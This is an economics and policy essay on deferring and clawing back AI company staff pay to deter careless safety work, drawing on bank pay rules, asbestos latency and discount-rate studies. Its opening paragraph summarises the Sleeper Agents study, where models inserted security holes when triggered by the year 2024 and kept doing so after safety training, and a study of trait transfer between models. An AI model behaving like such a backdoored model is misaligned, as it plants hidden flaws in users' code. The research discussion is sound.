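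A hidden flaw might also pass from one model to the next, because developers often build new models from older ones or train them on older models' output. Experiments have reproduced parts of this process. In a 2024 experiment called Sleeper Agents, a team at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In a 2025 study of "subliminal learning", researchers gave one model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model developed the same preference, provided that both had started from the same base model. The researchers planted these traits on purpose, and nobody knows whether an accidental flaw would survive several generations of models and then cause a disaster.

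The slow spread of dangerous knowledge is the most speculative of these harms. A model might teach someone a technique for making a pathogen, and that person might teach others, years before anyone used it. No attack is publicly known to have started this way. If one did, investigators would struggle to trace it to a particular model, let alone to the employee who approved that model's release.

There is also a good argument that AI harms will surface quickly. A thief has reason to use a stolen model soon, since a better one may be freely available in two years. Millions of people may try a new model within weeks, so they have many chances to find its flaws. And if AI systems become dangerous within the next few years, disasters may also come in that time. A nonprofit sued OpenAI within months of the Hugging Face breach.

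This argument is probably right about most accidents during testing. It is weaker for flaws that appear only under rare conditions, such as a particular date, because heavy use may never produce those conditions. A stolen model doesn't get worse at hacking over time, although its targets' defences may improve. The average delay could plausibly be months for some harms and decades for others, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

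### The chance that harm surfaces in time

Suppose that a harm which has not yet surfaced is equally likely to do so in any given year, however long it has already lain hidden. The delay then follows an exponential distribution. If the average delay is m years and the holding period is H years, the chance that the harm surfaces in time is

h = 1 − e^(−H/m)

With an average delay of ten years, h is 33% for a four-year holding period, 50% for seven years and 63% for ten. Even a holding period as long as the average delay misses more than a third of cases. The result depends heavily on the average, which is why the speed of AI progress matters so much:

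| Average delay | Surfaces within 4 years | Within 7 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 years | 33% | 50% | 63% |
| 30 years | 12% | 21% | 28% |

With the ten-year average, the engineer's expected loss from skipping the check falls from $400 to $132. The company would need to put about $600 million of her pay at risk, instead of $200 million, to offset her $20,000 gain. This hardly changes her decision, because the expected loss was already far smaller than the gain.

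The delay matters more where the threat of losing pay would otherwise have deterred her. Suppose that skipping the check also added a 2% chance of a smaller accident, such as a break-in at another company. If such an accident were certain to come to light within four years, she would expect to lose $80,000, four times what she gains. If it took ten years on average to come to light, she would expect to lose about $26,000, which is only just enough to deter her.

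### How long banks hold pay

Bank regulators have faced similar delays, and have more than once changed how long pay must be deferred. Britain's first deferral rules set a minimum of three years. A parliamentary commission then urged regulators to make banks defer a substantial part of pay for up to ten years, because bad loans and misconduct can take a long time to emerge. In 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set minimums of seven years for senior managers, five for risk managers and three to five for other material risk-takers, according to its *CP16/24* (2024). The PRA thought five to seven years was close to the length of an average business cycle and to the time in which the results of risky decisions were most likely to appear. A later European directive raised the three-year minimum to four. Clawback ran for seven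 to ten years, according to Hoffmann and colleagues.

In October 2025, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered by it. They also abolished a rule that made senior bankers hold deferred shares for up to a year after receiving them. Together, these changes reduced the longest wait for a full bonus from eight years to four, according to the regulators' announcement, PRA (2025). Under the PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), clawback still lasts at least seven years for most material risk-takers, and banks can extend it to ten for senior managers. Lower-paid risk-takers generally face five years of clawback, and banks need not defer any of their pay.

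The main evidence for deferring pay for four years comes from an internal study of how long banks took to discover the bad results of their staff's decisions. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that 70% of these results came to light within four years but less than half within three. One respondent to the consultation had asked for three years, arguing that most problems appear by then, which the PRA's figures contradicted.

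The regulators also wanted to bring Britain's rules closer to those of other countries and simplify them. Banks had complained that seven-year deferral made it hard to recruit, including from technology companies. There was evidence, too, that banks had responded to long deferral by raising total pay and giving more of it as fixed salary, which they can't cancel after a mistake. This is one reason an AI company couldn't hold pay for longer without drawbacks.

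The 70% figure probably overstates the share of problems that come to light within four years, since a study of discovered mistakes can't include those that nobody has found yet. The PRA's figures also show that the exponential formula is only a rough guide. An exponential curve that reached 70% at four years would have reached about 60% at three, but the PRA's figures imply that more than a fifth of the problems came to light in the fourth year. Releasing the pay a year earlier would therefore have missed many more problems.

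Banks can also release much of the money before the four years are up. Senior managers can now receive their first instalment after one year instead of three. Banks need to defer only 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, which comes to £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, compared with £600,000 under the old rules. If the £468,000 vests in four equal yearly instalments, a bank that discovers a lapse in the fourth year has only £117,000 left to cancel. For a harm with an average delay of ten years, the bank could expect to cancel 22% of the deferred pay, compared with 33% if it released everything at the end. It would have to recover the rest by clawback.

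The regulators accept that more problems may now emerge after the deferral period, and they rely on two existing policies to limit the damage. The first is that banks should freeze the awards of anyone under investigation until they reach a decision. This helps only if somebody already suspects a problem, which is unlikely with a latent harm. The second is that banks may cut awards from years other than the one in which the employee made the mistake. This is more useful, because an employee who stays at a bank usually has some recent bonus outstanding. If a bank discovers in 2035 that an employee made a mistake in 2027, it can't cancel her 2027 bonus, but it can cancel what remains of her bonuses from 2031 onwards.

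### Asbestos

Some harms take so long to appear that no bank's pay rules would catch them. The best-known example is asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral once common in insulation, roofing and car brakes. It can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, chest or abdomen that typically kills within two years of diagnosis. *Latent period for malignant mesothelioma of occupational origin* (1992) pooled 1,105 cases from earlier articles. None appeared within ten years of first exposure at work, 96% took at least 20 years, and the median delay was at least 32 years. *Mesothelioma risk after 40 years since first exposure to asbestos*, which combined data on 22,048 exposed people, found a median delay of 38.4 years for the form that affects the lining of the lungs. Half of the patients with that form had been exposed for less than four years.

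If a factory manager had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, even a ten-year holding period on the manager's pay would have ended before any of those 1,105 cancers appeared. With a median delay of 32 years, the exponential formula predicts that about a fifth of cases will surface within ten years, which is too optimistic because none did. If an AI harm had a similar minimum delay, a harm trigger with a shorter holding period would be useless.

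Few of the people responsible for asbestos exposure were still around to pay for the harm it caused. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that American asbestos use peaked in 1973, while mesothelioma peaked in the early 2000s, at about 2,500 new cases a year. A manager who was 50 in 1973 would have been about 80 by then. By 2011, about 100 companies had also gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos claims, according to the GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011).

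Victims of those companies could usually claim against a trust. American bankruptcy law lets a company hand its asbestos liabilities and some of its assets to a trust, which pays present and future victims while the reorganised company carries on free of their claims. The GAO counted 60 trusts with about $37 billion between them. From 1988 to 2010 they paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, an average of roughly $5,300 across claims for cancer and milder diseases. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), the trusts acknowledge that they can't pay claims in full, so they pay a set percentage to keep enough money for people who fall ill later. The campaign group Public Citizen reported that the Manville trust at one point paid 5 cents on the dollar. The trusts compensated some victims but took nothing back from the managers who had made the decisions. This problem gets worse when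 the employer itself has failed.

A conduct trigger could in principle have worked much sooner. Doctors recognised that asbestos caused lung disease as early as 1900, and researchers had linked it to mesothelioma by 1960. In the first successful lawsuits, victims' lawyers produced evidence that manufacturers had known of the dangers and concealed them, or could reasonably have foreseen them. A company could have punished concealment without waiting for the cancers to appear, but it would have been unlikely to do so if it was itself concealing the dangers.

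Asbestos is a poor guide to how long AI harms will take to appear, because its delay comes from how the disease develops in the body. With a stolen model, the delay would depend on when somebody chose to use it. But if an AI harm did take 30 years to appear, a company trying to recover pay would have the same trouble finding anyone to recover it from.

### When the employee leaves

An employee can escape the threat by changing jobs, as well as by retiring or dying. When a banker resigns, her employer often cancels the deferred pay she hasn't yet received. Her new employer may replace it to persuade her to move, which is known as a buy-out. She then has about as much deferred pay as before, but she won't lose any of it if her old work turns out to have been careless.

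Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority thought bankers could protect themselves from malus and clawback simply by changing employers, according to a summary by the law firm BDBF. The clawback rules of the time covered only pay that had vested before the employee left, so they missed awards that a new employer had bought out, according to a Bank of England summary of an earlier consultation.

The engineer's case shows how much departures matter. Suppose that staff stay for five years on average, that the chance of leaving is the same every year, and that leaving ends the threat completely. If s is the average stay, the chance that the harm surfaces while she is still there and her pay is still at risk becomes

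h = s/(s + m) × (1 − e^(−H × (1/m + 1/s)))

With a ten-year average delay and a four-year holding period, this is 23% instead of 33%. Her expected loss from the smaller accident falls from about $26,000 to under $19,000, so it no longer outweighs the $20,000 she gains by skipping the check. If the company could also cancel awards from later years, as British banks can, her pay would remain at risk for as long as she stayed. Even then, h would be only one third, because she would probably leave before the harm surfaced. If the average stay were two years, h would be one sixth.

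The real effect may be worse, because the formula assumes that people leave for reasons unrelated to their lapses. The engineer is the first to know that she skipped the check, and she can look for another job if she starts to worry about it. She would have little trouble finding one, and Meta's largest offers to rivals' staff could replace almost any award an employee would lose by moving.

In theory, good outside offers can help deferral work. In the model by Hoffmann and colleagues, moderate deferral reliably makes bankers more careful only if they could earn a lot elsewhere. Rivals' offers then fix the value of a banker's pay, so her employer can't make her more careful just by enlarging her bonus. It has to make the bonus depend on a longer record of success, and a deferral rule pushes it in that direction. But this result concerns the offers she has when she agrees to her contract.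 A later offer with a buy-out can release her from the threat that the contract was meant to create.

Since January 2017, when a British bank buys out a new hire's unvested pay, it has had to keep the replacement award open to cuts for her work at her old employer. The PRA's *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016) sets out the rules. On request, the old employer gives the employee a statement of her unvested pay and of how long malus and clawback apply to it. The new employer can't buy out more than the total on such statements, and it must tell the old employer about the buy-out. If the old employer later finds misbehaviour, a material error or a material failure of risk management, it sends the new employer a reduction notice. The new employer must then cut the award by that amount, even if it disagrees with the old employer's finding, unless it has already made the cut.

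Other rules block some obvious ways around this. The PRA expects a buy-out to vest no faster than the award it replaces. Banks must also make employees promise not to hedge against losing pay, for example by arranging for someone else to reimburse them. But if an employee has left with vested pay, the PRA only asks the bank to consider all relevant factors in deciding whether it is reasonable to pursue them.

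The system works only if the same regulator covers both employers. It no longer covers a banker who moves to a technology company, and since December 2023 the buy-out rules have not applied to small banks. The equivalent gap in AI would be large, because researchers often leave big developers to found or join start-ups.

No AI company is publicly known to honour a competitor's malus decisions. A developer could write clawback into its contracts and pursue people after they left, but it couldn't order a rival to cancel shares the rival had granted them. An agreement between developers could fill the gap, though each would have to trust the others not to send reduction notices merely to punish people for leaving. The British rules partly guard against this by requiring banks to let employees under investigation put their side of the case, and by barring reduction notices based only on a fall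 in the old employer's profits. An AI version would need at least these protections, and probably an outside body to hear disputes, before staff or rival companies would be likely to accept it.

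## Why not hold the pay for longer?

If harm takes ten years on average to surface, holding the pay for ten years or more lets the company catch more of it before paying out. But the longer someone must wait for her money, the less she values it today, so the threat of losing it deters her less. Which effect is larger depends mostly on her personal discount rate.

### How steeply people discount later pay

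Senior executives seem to discount later pay steeply. Pepper and Gore (2013), in *The Economic Psychology of Incentives*, report a survey from late 2011 in which 756 executives around the world chose between sums of money at different dates. One question offered a 75% chance of $37,500 the next day or a 75% chance of $90,000 in three years. Someone who values the two equally is discounting at 34% a year. Another version raised the earlier sum to $56,250, which lowers that rate to 17%. Executives earning more than $350,000 were offered larger sums. From the answers to both versions, Pepper and Gore estimated a typical rate of 33%, at a time when safe investments paid about 1%. The rate was 36% in financial services and 38% among the youngest executives. Executives who already had long-term incentives were no more patient than those who didn't.

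The choices were hypothetical, and only about 6% of the 12,860 executives invited took part. The survey tested only two rates, and its estimates rest on a straight line through the results, so they are of little use for anyone whose rate is far from both. Country estimates range from about 15% in Germany to 70% in Mexico, which suggests a lot of noise. Still, even the German figure is far above what the executives could have earned on savings.

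Better evidence comes from the American armed forces, which have twice let large numbers of people choose between real sums. After the Cold War, the government needed to shrink the forces and offered mid-career personnel either a lump sum or yearly payments to leave. According to *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments* (Horowitz, Tate and Warner, 2017), the lump sum was 15% of annual basic pay for each year served. The yearly payment was 2.5% of annual basic pay for each year served, and it lasted for twice as many years as the person had served. Someone with ten years' service and basic pay of $30,000 could take $45,000 immediately or $7,500 a year for 20 years.

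Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, studied more than 65,000 military personnel who chose between a lump sum and yearly payments. Most took the lump sum, although anyone with a discount rate below about 17% should have taken the yearly payments. Their estimates of individual discount rates ranged from zero to over 30%, depending on factors such as age, education and the size of the payment. Horowitz and colleagues put the average at 12% to 13% after inflation. They also say that enlisted personnel averaged more than 30% and officers more than 10%, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

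The other choice came between 2001 and 2007, when personnel in their fifteenth year of service could take $30,000 in cash and a smaller pension, or no cash and a larger pension. *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness* (Simon, Warner and Pleeter, 2015) estimated discount rates of about 7% for enlisted personnel and 2% to 4.3% for officers. The average was about 5.7%, less than half the figure from the 1990s.

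The circumstances probably explain much of the gap. In the 1990s, people were leaving at short notice during a recession, while the forces were dismissing others, so many would have needed cash to get by. Those choosing a pension in the 2000s were staying in work and had time to think. In *Discount Rate Analysis for Lump Sum Retirement Options*, Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2018) regard the lower figure as the better guide to pension decisions. They also point out that a third of the enlisted personnel in the later study were putting money into a retirement plan that returned 3% to 5% a year after inflation, with no employer contribution. People who discounted at 12% would have had little reason to do so. Warner worked on both studies and on this review, so the review isn't an independent check. But the three also report that South Korea's armed forces offer a lump sum that implies a rate of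 about 13%, and that only about 10% of retiring personnel take it.

Nobody appears to have measured the rate for staff at AI companies. They are well educated, and many have already sold shares for cash, so they should be under less financial pressure than a sergeant who has just lost his job. That suggests their rate is closer to the lower military figure. However, many are young, and they may have unusual views about the next ten years.

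### The best holding period for one employee

The engineer's case shows how much the rate matters. Suppose the company pays her only at the end of the holding period, H, and that harm takes m years on average to surface. The chance that harm surfaces in time is 1 − e^(−H/m), as before. At a yearly discount rate of r, a dollar she would receive in H years is worth 1/(1 + r)^H to her today. The strength of the threat is proportional to the two multiplied together:

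h × d = (1 − e^(−H/m)) / (1 + r)^H

With an average delay of ten years, this gives:

| Holding period | h × d at 30% a year | h × d at 5.7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% | 9% |
| 3 years | 12% | 22% |
| 4 years | 12% | 26% |
| 7 years | 8% | 34% |
| 10 years | 5% | 36% |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 29% |

At 30%, the threat is strongest at just over three years. At 5.7%, it is strongest at just over ten. The general formula for the best holding period is

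H = m × ln(1 + 1/(m × ln(1 + r)))

This period gets longer as the average delay grows, but it never exceeds 1/ln(1 + r), which is 3.8 years when r is 30% and 18 years when r is 5.7%. If an employee is impatient enough, the company can't cover slow harms by making her wait longer for her pay.

In the earlier example of a smaller accident, a four-year holding period gave her an expected loss of about $26,000, more than the $20,000 she gains by skipping the check. If she discounts at 5.7%, the loss falls to about $21,000, which is still barely enough to deter her, and holding the pay for ten years raises it to $29,000. If she discounts at 30%, the loss is only about $9,000 with a four-year holding period, and no other period raises it noticeably. To deter her, the company would have to put more than twice as much of her pay at risk.

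A company that doesn't know its employees' discount rates might hold pay for five years. With the same ten-year delay, the threat of losing that pay is about 90% of its maximum strength for an employee who discounts at 30%, and just over 80% for one who discounts at 5.7%. Holding pay for ten years is ideal for the patient employee, but it reduces the threat to less than 40% of its maximum for the impatient one.

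Clawback has an advantage here because the engineer gets her pay at once and the company can reclaim it if harm surfaces later. She discounts the loss only over the time until the harm surfaces, so a longer clawback period always makes the threat stronger. At a 30% discount rate, her expected loss would be about $21,500 with ten years of clawback, compared with $3,700 if the company withheld the pay for ten years.

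This assumes the company can always get the money back. If it succeeded half the time, the $21,500 would fall to under $11,000, barely more than the best result from deferral. Hoffmann and colleagues cite enforcement problems as a reason to concentrate on malus, and in their model an impatient manager has already spent any pay that has vested. Long clawback is therefore most useful against people who keep their wealth where the company can reach it, such as in shares it still holds for them.

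### What beliefs about AI add

Some people who work on AI expect it to transform the world or destroy it within a few years, and either expectation could change how much they care about later pay. A standard way to think about this is the Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here ρ is the rate at which a person discounts the future, both because it is later and because she may not be alive to enjoy it. Her spending grows at rate g, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as she spends more. If θ is one, doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar.

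The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. If people expect AI to cause extinction, they have less reason to save because they may not live to spend the money. They also have less reason to save if they expect AI to bring very fast growth, because they will be rich anyway. Both beliefs make money received later worth less to them and should push up interest rates. The economists took low long-term interest rates as a sign that investors expected neither outcome soon.

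The effect on an individual could be large. Suppose the engineer starts with a discount rate of 5.7% but also sees a 20% chance that AI kills everyone in the next four years. That risk, about 5.4% a year, raises her rate to nearly 12%. With an average delay of ten years, the best holding period falls from ten years to a little over six. If she also expects her spending to grow by an extra 10% a year, and θ is one, her rate rises to 23% and the best period falls to about four years. Deferred pay then has almost as little influence on her as on Pepper and Gore's executives, even though she isn't impatient in the ordinary sense.

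Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, seems to hold such beliefs. In his resignation post, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios. Impatience can't explain why he gave up the shares, since even a discount rate of 30% a year takes only about 4% off the value of an award two months away. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which suggests that he wanted people to see he had no stake in it. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His resignation is better evidence that conscience can outweigh a large award than that people who fear extinction discount future pay heavily.

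The same beliefs can also make later money more valuable. A person who expects AI to take her job should want savings to live on afterwards. If she expects her spending to fall, g in the Ramsey rule is negative. If she expects it to halve within four years, and θ is one, an extra dollar at that point will be worth twice as much to her as a dollar now, before she discounts it for the wait. At the basic rate of 5.7%, this would raise her expected loss from the smaller accident from about $21,000 to $42,000.

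Uncertainty strengthens this effect. If she thinks her spending is equally likely to double or halve, an extra dollar will be worth either half or twice as much to her as it is now. The average is 1.25 times its current value, so she values later money more than if she expected her spending to stay the same.

It is unclear which belief dominates for AI company staff. An engineer with $4 million in shares has less to fear from unemployment than most people, but those shares may be her protection. If AI replaces engineers, her employer could become much more valuable, so her award would be worth the most when she has lost her salary. Losing the award to malus would then hurt a great deal. Fear of extinction only weakens the deterrent, and no award is large enough to fix that, because someone who expects to die in a catastrophe doesn't care whether the company would have cancelled her pay afterwards.

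### What the employer gains by waiting

The calculation so far uses a fixed award of $4 million, but a company can offer people more if it asks them to wait. Pepper and Gore suspect that boards already do this and that it helps explain why executive pay has risen so much. For an award paid in ten years to be worth $4 million to the engineer today, the company would have to promise about $7 million if she discounts at 5.7% and $55 million if she discounts at 30%.

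Hoffmann and colleagues ask when a company would choose to pay, given this cost. In their model, a bank manager decides once how carefully to manage risk. Nobody can observe her care, but the more careful she is, the less likely the bank is to fail at any later date. The bank's survival is the only evidence of her care, because careful and reckless managers may show the same profits for years. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the cheapest contract pays a single bonus on a single date, and only if the bank has survived until then.

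The bonus motivates her more if it is larger or if the bank's survival is more informative about her care. The model measures how informative survival is by the percentage by which a little more care would raise the chance of survival. This percentage is zero on the first day, since the bank will survive the day whatever she does. If the yearly chance of failure stays constant, this percentage grows in proportion to time, so surviving eight years is twice as informative as surviving four.

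Let B be what the bonus is worth to the manager today, T the payout date in years and k the speed at which information builds up. To get a certain level of care, the bank needs B × k × T to equal C, the cost to her of taking slightly more care. The bank can invest the money while she waits, so the delay costs it only the difference between her discount rate and the market interest rate, which the model calls Δr. Its cost today is

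B × e^(Δr × T) = C × e^(Δr × T) / (k × T)

Waiting increases both the top and the bottom of this fraction. At first the bottom grows faster, because early information is scarce and valuable. The cost is lowest when another year's growth in information, 1/T, equals the cost of impatience, Δr, so the best payout date is T = 1/Δr.

If the engineer discounts at 30% and the market rate is 5%, Δr is about 0.21 with continuous compounding, and the best time to pay her is after a little under five years. The same level of care would cost the company about 10% more if it waited seven years, 46% more if it waited ten, and six times as much if it waited twenty. If she discounts at 5.7% and the market rate is 2.5%, the best time is more than 30 years away. If she is no more impatient than investors, impatience gives the company no reason to pay her before all the information is in.

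Employees' beliefs about AI therefore matter less to the company if investors share them. If everyone expects rapid growth, market interest rates should rise along with the engineer's discount rate, leaving Δr about the same. The company has a problem when its staff expect extinction or enormous wealth and its lenders don't.

With a constant failure rate, 1/Δr is an upper limit on the wait, because it assumes the company is free to choose the size of the bonus, B. If a rival offers the engineer a lot of money, her employer has to match it. B is then larger than the employer would have chosen, so the employer needs less information to get the same care from her. When B doubles, the necessary wait halves. Companies competing hard for staff should therefore pay earlier than 1/Δr, even if they want careful work.

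The limit can fail when harm never appears early. If the harm from a flaw can't appear in the first ten years, as with the asbestos cancers, the best payout date is ten years later. For the employee who discounts at 30%, the extra wait would also make it more than eight times as expensive for the company to get the same care from her, so it would probably give up on deferral.

### Why a little more deferral can help and a lot can backfire

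A company might still hold pay for less time than would be best for society, because it doesn't bear all the harm. A regulator's rule requiring a longer wait helps only if it lowers the company's cost of getting extra care from its employees.

An example with invented numbers shows why strong outside offers help. Because of rivals' offers, the engineer's package must be worth $4 million to her today, and Δr is 0.05. Her employer gets the care it wants by paying her everything after four years, for which it must set aside $4.89 million now. Paying after five years instead would make her incentive 25% stronger but cost $5.14 million. The employer decides that the additional care isn't worth the extra $250,000.

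Now the regulator bans payment before the fifth year. To keep the old incentive, the company needs to defer only $3.2 million, because each deferred dollar now depends on a longer record. It pays the other $0.8 million immediately as salary, since the engineer would otherwise leave. This costs $4.91 million, slightly more than before. The stronger incentive still costs $5.14 million, so the price of the extra care has dropped to $227,000, and the company may decide to buy it after all. The table shows what happens if the regulator keeps going:

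| Earliest payout allowed | Deferred pay needed for the old incentive | Paid at once as salary | Extra cost of a 25% stronger incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (company pays after 4 years) | $4.0 million | None | $250,000 |
| 5 years | $3.2 million | $0.8 million | $227,000 |
| 10 years | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | $259,000 |
| 20 years | $0.8 million | $3.2 million | $344,000 |

When pay is held for about nine years, extra care costs the company as much as it did without the rule, and beyond that it costs more. A stronger incentive requires more deferred pay, and each additional deferred dollar is expensive when the wait is very long, so the company does better by settling for less care. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that a long enough wait has this effect whatever people could earn elsewhere, and that in the limit the company stops paying for care.

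If outside offers are weak, the company can adjust the size of the bonus freely, and even a short extension may not make managers more careful. The effect depends on how information arrives. In the paper's examples, slightly longer deferral makes managers more careful if the bank learns more in each further year than in the one before, and less careful if it learns most in the early years. With a constant failure rate, a small extension has no effect. This is mildly encouraging for latent harms, because the later years should reveal more about them.

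The table also shows that a rule meant to put more pay at risk can put less at risk. Under a ten-year minimum, the company can keep the old incentive with only $1.6 million deferred, and malus cannot reach the remaining $2.4 million. Hoffmann and colleagues say that a 2018 study by Colonnello and others is consistent with a shift from bonus to salary. That study examined the European Union's cap on bonuses, so it is only indirect evidence about deferral. The British regulators' finding that banks raised fixed pay under long deferral is more direct evidence, but banks also faced the cap in those years, so the two causes are hard to separate.

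An AI company could make the same move without raising salaries, by granting more shares that vest immediately. To stop this, a regulator could extend clawback to all pay, as Martin Wheatley considered when he ran Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. In the model, this works well when outside offers are strong, because the company can no longer replace deferred pay with safe pay and has to ask for more care. But the model leaves out the difficulty of reclaiming salary that someone has already spent, and people might demand much higher pay before accepting such terms.

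### How well the model fits AI companies

Moderate deferral works most reliably when employees have strong outside offers, and few employees have better ones than frontier AI researchers. The reason for regulating also applies to AI companies, since one that can't pay for a catastrophe may take too little care, much like a bank that expects a bailout. According to the paper, deferral rules work the same way whatever the precise source of the gap between private and social interests.

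But the model leaves out later buy-outs, which can free an employee from the threat. The rule also affects outside offers. If every developer has to defer pay, none can offer as much as before, so staff have less to gain by moving. The paper sketches this with two competing banks and an unregulated sector. In AI, that sector would include start-ups and foreign developers, so a national rule might do little to reduce the best offers.

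The manager in the model can also bring down the whole bank. The head of a frontier lab, or whoever decides to release an AI model, might have that much power over the company, but an engineer is one of thousands. The company's survival is almost no evidence of whether she ran a particular check. An incident in the system she tested would be better evidence, but the company would have to trace it to her work. Otherwise, she would wait years for her pay while the company gathered information mostly about her colleagues.

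Another assumption is that the manager doesn't mind risk, but most of Pepper and Gore's executives did. On average, they preferred a certain payment to an even chance of slightly more than twice as much. AI staff with most of their wealth in their employer's shares may also dislike risk, in which case they would want extra pay for the uncertainty as well as the wait. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that risk aversion would complicate the best contract without changing their main results.

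A harder problem is that AI companies pay people to be quick as well as careful. In 2019, the economist Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden made a similar criticism of a draft by Hoffmann and colleagues, saying it left out risk-taking, the behaviour regulators worry about most. The published version replies that the same forces would apply if managers chose both effort and risk, but it doesn't fully work out this case.

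An earlier model by the same economists, in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015), comes closer to the engineer's position. In the model, an employee has to win business and also check that it is sound. Her employer sees at once whether she has won a deal but learns about her diligence only later. If winning deals is important, the employer may pay her an immediate bonus for it, regardless of how the deals turn out. A deferral rule delays this bonus, and the employer may as well make it depend on later results too, so diligence improves. If the employer was paying no such bonus, the rule can reduce diligence by making it more expensive.

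For AI, this suggests deferring launch bonuses first. An engineer who is promised $20,000 for finishing on schedule would have a reason to check her work if she got the money two years later, and only if nothing had gone wrong. The case for longer deferral is weaker for a tester whose only job is safety. She probably has no launch bonus to defer, and her employer might respond to the extra cost by asking less of her.

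All of these results depend on how impatient employees are, and von Thadden pointed out that only the employees know this. A company could find out by offering each person a choice between a smaller award after four years and a larger one after eight, much as the American armed forces did. But an engineer who had skipped checks, or expected to, would also choose the earlier payment, because she would want her money before anyone noticed.

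## Who takes the money back when the firm has failed?

Deferred pay and clawback deter only if somebody eventually cancels or recovers the pay, however well the company times the holding period. The deterrence condition includes this as c, the chance of collection, which a catastrophe could lower in several ways. The company might be insolvent, with worthless shares and no money for lawyers. A receiver, a bankruptcy trustee or the state might take over its claims against staff. The company might survive under a board that doesn't want to enforce those claims. Or the disaster might leave no working court and nobody to bring a claim. All of these except the last have happened in bank failures.

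### When the company is insolvent

If the engineer's skipped check led to a catastrophe that bankrupted her employer, her unvested shares would become worthless. If her whole $4 million is still in shares, skipping the check adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it, an expected loss of $400, the same as before. That gives her some reason to be careful, but she would have the same reason under any ordinary share award, so malus adds nothing. A scheme could take something extra from her only if she had already turned shares into cash.

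Bank executives had sold many shares before the 2008 crisis. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal that March, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September. Lehman's chief executive held shares that had been worth $931 million at their peak. Some commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged reckless decisions, because the executives had lost their own fortunes.

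Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, used company filings to work out what the top five executives at each bank had taken out since 2000, leaving aside their salaries. The figures are in January 2009 dollars:

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
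| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29 million | None |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Gain over the period | $664 million | $413 million |

Neither bank clawed back any of the bonuses, although the record profits they were based on had largely disappeared. Neither bank's pay arrangements required executives to return the money.

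The figures show that a person can lose several hundred million dollars on paper when a company fails and still come out well ahead, but they don't prove that anyone took risks in order to cash out. The executives would have been much richer if their banks had survived, and Bebchuk and colleagues take the large holdings the executives kept as a sign that they didn't see the collapse coming.

AI staff who sell shares before a listing, as many at Anthropic and OpenAI have done, would also keep the proceeds if the company later failed, unless their contracts said otherwise. Bankruptcy law probably wouldn't help much to recover the money. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee can undo some payments that a company made in the two years before it filed. But when outside investors buy an employee's shares, as they did in Anthropic's most recent sale, the money never belonged to the company.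 To recover it, the trustee would need a clawback clause that covered the proceeds of share sales.

### When a receiver inherits the claim

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) usually becomes its receiver and takes over its assets, including any claims against the people who ran it.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after rising interest rates caused heavy losses on its long-term bonds. Press reports at the time said staff had received their annual bonuses a few hours before regulators closed the bank. Chief executive Gregory Becker had sold about $3.6 million of shares less than two weeks before the failure, through a trading plan he set up in January. The trading plans that most of Anthropic's staff must now use would also leave nothing for a receiver.

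The FDIC sued Becker and 16 other former executives and directors in January 2025. According to Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025), it accused them of ignoring the bank's own risk policies and objected to a $294 million dividend the bank paid its parent company less than three months before it failed. A judge let the case proceed that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025). The case was still pending almost three and a half years after the failure, PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC* reports. Because the FDIC is suing for damages, it must prove negligence or a breach of duty. A contract that let it reclaim a bonus on simpler grounds might have been quicker to enforce.

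The FDIC has already won a related case against a trust acting for the creditors of the bank's former parent. The trust wanted $1.71 billion that the parent had kept on deposit at the bank. In August 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman let the FDIC keep the money because the parent's officers had mismanaged the bank's risks and approved the dividend, according to ArentFox Schiff, the law firm that represented the FDIC. She had ruled in February that the FDIC needed to show only ordinary negligence by the officers, not gross negligence, as Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) explains.

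This shows that a receiver can prove mismanagement in court and recover a very large sum for it. But the $1.71 billion came out of the parent's estate, at the expense of its creditors, and the judgment took nothing from the officers' pay. A receiver's job is to recover as much money as possible, which often means pursuing a company or an insurer before a person. McGuireWoods' *Parent Company Beware* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a federal court in North Carolina sided with the FDIC over control of the failed bank's insurance claims.

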